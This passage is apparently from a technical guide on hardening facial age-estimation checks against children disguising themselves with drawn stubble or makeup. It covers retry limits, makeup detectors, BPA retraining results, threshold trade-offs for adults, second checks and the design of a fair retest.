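The median (middle) estimate across a clip's frames is less sensitive to a brief grimace than the mean. If five frames give 16, 16, 17, 17 and 24, their mean is 18 and their median is 17. Neither helps if the user grimaces for the whole clip.

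A service can also combine attempts. Suppose a 16-year-old has a 9% chance of passing each attempt, and a 20-year-old has a 9% chance of failing each one. If one pass in three independent attempts is enough, the 16-year-old gets in 25% of the time. If the service requires two passes out of three, that chance falls to 2.3%, and the 20-year-old's chance of being wrongly refused is also 2.3%. Everyone then needs at least two scans, and the benefit is smaller if the attempts are not independent.

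A limit on retries works only if the service can recognise a returning user. A child can avoid a limit tied to an account by opening another account. A limit tied to a device requires the service to keep a record of the device, and it could lock out a parent after a child has used up the attempts on a shared tablet.

### Detecting makeup and drawn features

A detector for makeup or drawn-on hair would also flag many honest adults. Sending them to a second check is fairer than refusing them, but it can still be expensive.

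Suppose 50 of 10,000 users are children with drawn stubble, and a detector recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 45 of the children and about 500 other people, many of whom could be men with real beards. If the stubble would have got 20% of those 45 children past the estimator, the service would carry out about 540 extra checks to prevent nine wrong passes. The service can reduce the number of these checks by flagging only people the estimator has passed, since everyone else already faces a second check.

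No published test appears to measure how well any detector distinguishes drawn stubble from real stubble in an age check. A team that wants to use one would have to test it on adults as well as children, measuring how often it misses drawn stubble and how often it mistakes real stubble for drawn.

### Retraining with altered pictures

Sarridis and colleagues tested whether retraining could reduce the failures they had found. They froze the part of each of their seven models that converts a face into a list of numbers, called features, and trained a small two-layer classifier on those features to decide whether the person was under 13. This takes much less computation than retraining a whole model. They trained on photographs from the FairFace collection and added pictures of children with digital stubble, moustaches, eye makeup or lipstick. The number of added pictures equalled 1%, 5% or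 10% of the underage samples.

They compared ordinary training with four methods for reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts. The most successful was BPA, short for bias pseudo-attributes, which Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, designed for cases where nobody has labelled the shortcut. It works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the photographs.
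2. Within each class, here "underage" and "old enough", group photographs with similar features into clusters. One cluster might contain mostly children with stubble, even though nobody labelled the stubble.
3. Give every photograph in a cluster a weight equal to the cluster's average loss divided by its number of photographs. The loss is the penalty for wrong or uncertain answers during training.
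4. Train a new model in which photographs with larger weights count for more, and keep updating the weights as the losses change.

Suppose one cluster has 990 ordinary pictures of children with an average loss of 0.1, and another has 10 pictures with stubble and an average loss of 1.0. Each stubble picture gets a weight of 1.0/10 = 0.1, and each ordinary picture gets 0.1/990, or about 0.0001. Together, the 10 stubble pictures count ten times as much as the 990 others, so the new model can't reach a low loss while misjudging their ages.

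Seo and colleagues tested classifiers for various facial features on CelebA, with gender as the possible shortcut. For the label "young", BPA raised accuracy in the worst-scoring group from 52.8% to 74.3%. For "no beard", it raised that accuracy from 13.3% to only 40.0%, so a classifier can still perform poorly in its worst-scoring group after BPA is applied.

Sarridis and colleagues scored their age classifiers by the worst-group true negative rate, the lowest true negative rate among the four overlays. The table gives averages over three training runs.

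| Model | Ordinary training, 1% altered | BPA, 1% altered | Ordinary training, 10% altered | BPA, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 84.7% | 95.6% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| MiVOLO | 59.2% | 93.0% | 81.4% | 92.3% |
| ViT-Age | 80.6% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| SigLIP2 | 87.2% | 93.2% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 78.0% | 89.2% | 88.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.8% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
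| LLaVA-1.6 | 89.2% | 95.4% | 97.9% | 96.5% |

With 1% altered pictures, BPA was the best of the five methods for every model. MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble was 3.7% with BPA, compared with about 34% after ordinary training. With 10% altered pictures, ordinary training did better than BPA for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, so adding more of them may sometimes be enough. At 10%, MiVOLO's result with BPA also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points.

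The 59.2% for MiVOLO was measured after the model had been given a new classifier and ordinary training, but before BPA. The original model stopped only 29.8% of the same collection's children with stubble, so nearly half of the total improvement came before BPA. For LLaVA-1.6, the original model had a worst-group rate of 97.5%, higher than the 95.4% after BPA with 1% altered pictures. A team should compare a retrained version with the product it already has, as well as with another retrained version.

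### What the retraining test leaves open

Sarridis and colleagues used the same kinds of overlay in training and testing, so their results are good evidence that a model can learn to handle stubble drawn by a particular program. They don't establish that it would handle pencil on skin, a costume beard or anything else missing from its training pictures.

A more serious problem is that only children's pictures had overlays during training. The classifier could have learned that an overlay means "underage", which would replace the old shortcut with a new one. The test can't detect this because it contains only children, so a classifier that labelled everyone underage would score 100%.

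BPA's weights could also push the classifier towards labelling people as underage. If the training set has fewer children than adults, the clusters of children tend to be smaller, so each child's picture tends to get a larger weight. Some of the improvement may therefore come from classifying more people of any age as underage. Sarridis and colleagues do not report how many adults the retrained classifiers correctly classified as adults.

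Gaul and colleagues did measure errors on adults, but they did not test makeup or facial hair. They gave their estimator separate yes-or-no outputs for the ages 12, 15, 18 and 21. They also trained it on equal numbers of pictures from each age group and left out one poorly labelled photo collection. When each version was set to catch 99% of minors in the ordinary test images, 60% of the people flagged by the modified estimator were minors, compared with 45% for the plain one. The modified estimator therefore wrongly flagged about 44% fewer adults for the same number of minors caught.

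This result does not necessarily contradict the NIST finding that yes-or-no classifiers did no better than estimating an age and applying a threshold. Gaul and colleagues changed the training data and sampling as well as the outputs, and they had trained their plain estimator on a collection with few children. Their approach is worth trying if an estimator has the same weakness.

### Raising the threshold

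A higher threshold requires no retraining and gives some protection against changes nobody has thought of, but more adults will fall below it. If the estimates for the 17-year-old in the earlier example follow a bell curve centred on 17 with a standard deviation of 3 years, a threshold of 25 is 2.67 standard deviations above the centre, and 0.4% of estimates reach it.

Digital stubble raised estimates by an average of 2.9 years in the tests by Sarridis and colleagues. If a change in appearance raises every estimate by that much, the threshold is only 5.1/3 = 1.7 standard deviations above the centre, and 4.5% pass. All four disguises together raised estimates by an average of 7.7 years in the study by Shen and colleagues, and with that rise 46% pass. The next table gives the same calculation for other thresholds and for adults with the same spread of estimates.

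| Threshold | 17-year-olds who pass, no change | With +2.9 years | With +7.7 years | 22-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 74% | 99% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 9% | 36% | 89% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 46% | 84% | 5% |
| 28 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 14% | 98% | 25% |
| 33 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 84% |

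A threshold of 28 offsets the effect of the stubble, but almost every 22-year-old then needs a second check. To offset the effect of the full disguise, the service would also have to give most 30-year-olds a second check.

Real changes don't add the same number of years to every face, and both averages come from edited pictures. Estimators can also make large errors more often than a bell curve predicts. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results for 33 algorithms, the median pass rate for undisguised 17-year-olds was 7.8% at a threshold of 25 and 2.3% at 28. This increase in the threshold raised the median share of 20-year-olds sent to a second check from 75% to 93%. For all adults from 18 to 71, with each year of age counted equally, the median share rose from 11.9% to 18.5%.

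Their report also combines the pass rates for minors of different ages into one measure of "ineffectiveness", which buyers should treat with care. According to the text, 17-year-olds get the most weight, but the printed formula gives the most weight to the youngest. For several algorithms, we can reproduce the published values from the separate rates for ages 14 to 17 only by giving the youngest the most weight, so that a 14-year-old counts about 20 times as much as a 17-year-old. The combined figures therefore make the algorithms look safer than they are for children just under the limit.

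### Sending uncertain cases to another check

A service can also send someone to a second check when the estimates vary widely between frames or a detector finds makeup. This requires fewer checks than raising the threshold for everyone, but it won't catch a child whose estimate is consistently wrong.

The second check can be done without an identity document. Hanaoka and colleagues list other ways to establish age, including a payment card issued only to people who are old enough, age data from a trusted device, and a comparison of the person's face with a photo from an earlier session that verified their age.

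The second check has its own failures, since some children use an older person's document. The total share of children admitted is

share admitted = e + (1 − e) × d

where e is the share the estimator passes and d is the share of the others who get through the second check. Suppose d is 2%. With stubble and a threshold of 25, the service admits 4.5% + 95.5% × 2% = 6.4% of the 17-year-olds. A threshold of 28 reduces this to 2.3%. Raising it to 33 reduces it only to 2.0%, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the second check. At that point, the team would do better to improve the document check.

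Young adults are affected most. If 5% of 22-year-olds have no accepted document and no alternative is available, a threshold of 25 shuts out 84% × 5% = 4.2% of all 22-year-olds. Hardly any 40-year-olds would be shut out, because the estimator would pass nearly all of them. People who look young for their age, or who have a medical condition that affects growth or the shape of the face, may face the second check for years.

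A service should offer at least one route that needs neither a face scan nor an identity document, and let people choose it from the start. Someone with facial paralysis shouldn't have to fail three scans before seeing the alternative. These routes cost money to run and may collect more personal data than a face scan, so the team should include them in the test and the budget.

### Why adults belong in the retest

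Every remedy that stops more children could also stop more adults. After retraining in particular, the retest needs to include men with real beards, because a beard is useful evidence that a man is an adult. An estimator that has learned to ignore beards may underestimate these men's ages, and one that has learned to associate facial hair with disguised children could make a larger error.

The repeat test also needs to include adults wearing makeup. Makeup that hides wrinkles can already lower an age estimate, according to research that Anda and colleagues cite, and retraining could lower it further.

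With a challenge age of 25, most 20-year-olds fail with or without a beard, so testing them would show little about the effect of retraining. The effect should be clearest among people a little over 25. The retest should include adults from 18 to about 35, plus some older people wearing makeup that may hide their wrinkles. Some of the adults should wear the same drawn stubble as the children. If the new version stops far more of these adults than the old one did, it may have learned to reject drawn stubble.

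### A retest with unseen changes

An unseen change is one that the developers had no pictures of and did not know the tester would use. The tester should write the full list of changes before retraining begins, give the developers part of it and withhold the rest. The children in the retest should also be new to the developers.

| Type of change | Developers may train on | Tester holds back |
|---|---|---|
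| Facial hair | Digital stubble and moustache | Stubble drawn on the face, costume beard |
| Makeup | Digital lipstick and eye makeup | Real lipstick in several colours, ageing makeup |
| Light | Dim light from the front | Light from above, phone screen alone |
| Expression | Smile and frown | Serious face, sucked-in cheeks |
| Pose | Yaw and pitch separately | Yaw and pitch together |

Children's own accounts are a good source of ideas for the last column, such as the red lipstick that a 13-year-old girl mentioned to Nansen and colleagues.

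Each participant should scan their face using both the old and new versions of the complete product, with the capture filter, retry limit and second check switched on. The tester should record estimated ages and refused pictures separately. If the new version stops more children, these records will show whether the improvement comes from the estimator or from more refusals.

The team should set the release criterion before anyone sees the results. The limits in this example are for a service with a legal age limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25. An operator should choose stricter or looser limits depending on how much harm a wrong pass could do.

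- For bare faces and for each unseen change separately, the 95% upper bound on the share of 16- and 17-year-olds who pass the estimator is below 5%, counting all the attempts that the service allows.
- The share of adults sent to a second check rises by no more than 5 percentage points compared with the old version, including the margin of error. This applies separately to bearded men, clean-shaven men, adults wearing makeup and bare-faced women.
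- At least 99% of the adults complete the age check by some route, including those with disabilities and those without an identity document.
- No unseen change has a flip rate clearly above that of a second bare-faced scan, unless the team has investigated the cause and decided in writing to accept it.

The first condition allows at most eight teenagers to pass under any one change if 300 are tested, and none if 60 are tested. The condition applies to each change separately because a child can choose whichever change works best.

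If the product fails the retest and the developers study the results, the next round needs a new set of changes, and preferably new participants, because the developers have now seen how the product handled the old ones. McIlroy-Young also warns that a model can become less accurate after release as hairstyles change and users learn new tricks. The team should therefore repeat a smaller version of the retest at fixed intervals, and whenever the supplier updates the estimator or a new trick starts to spread.
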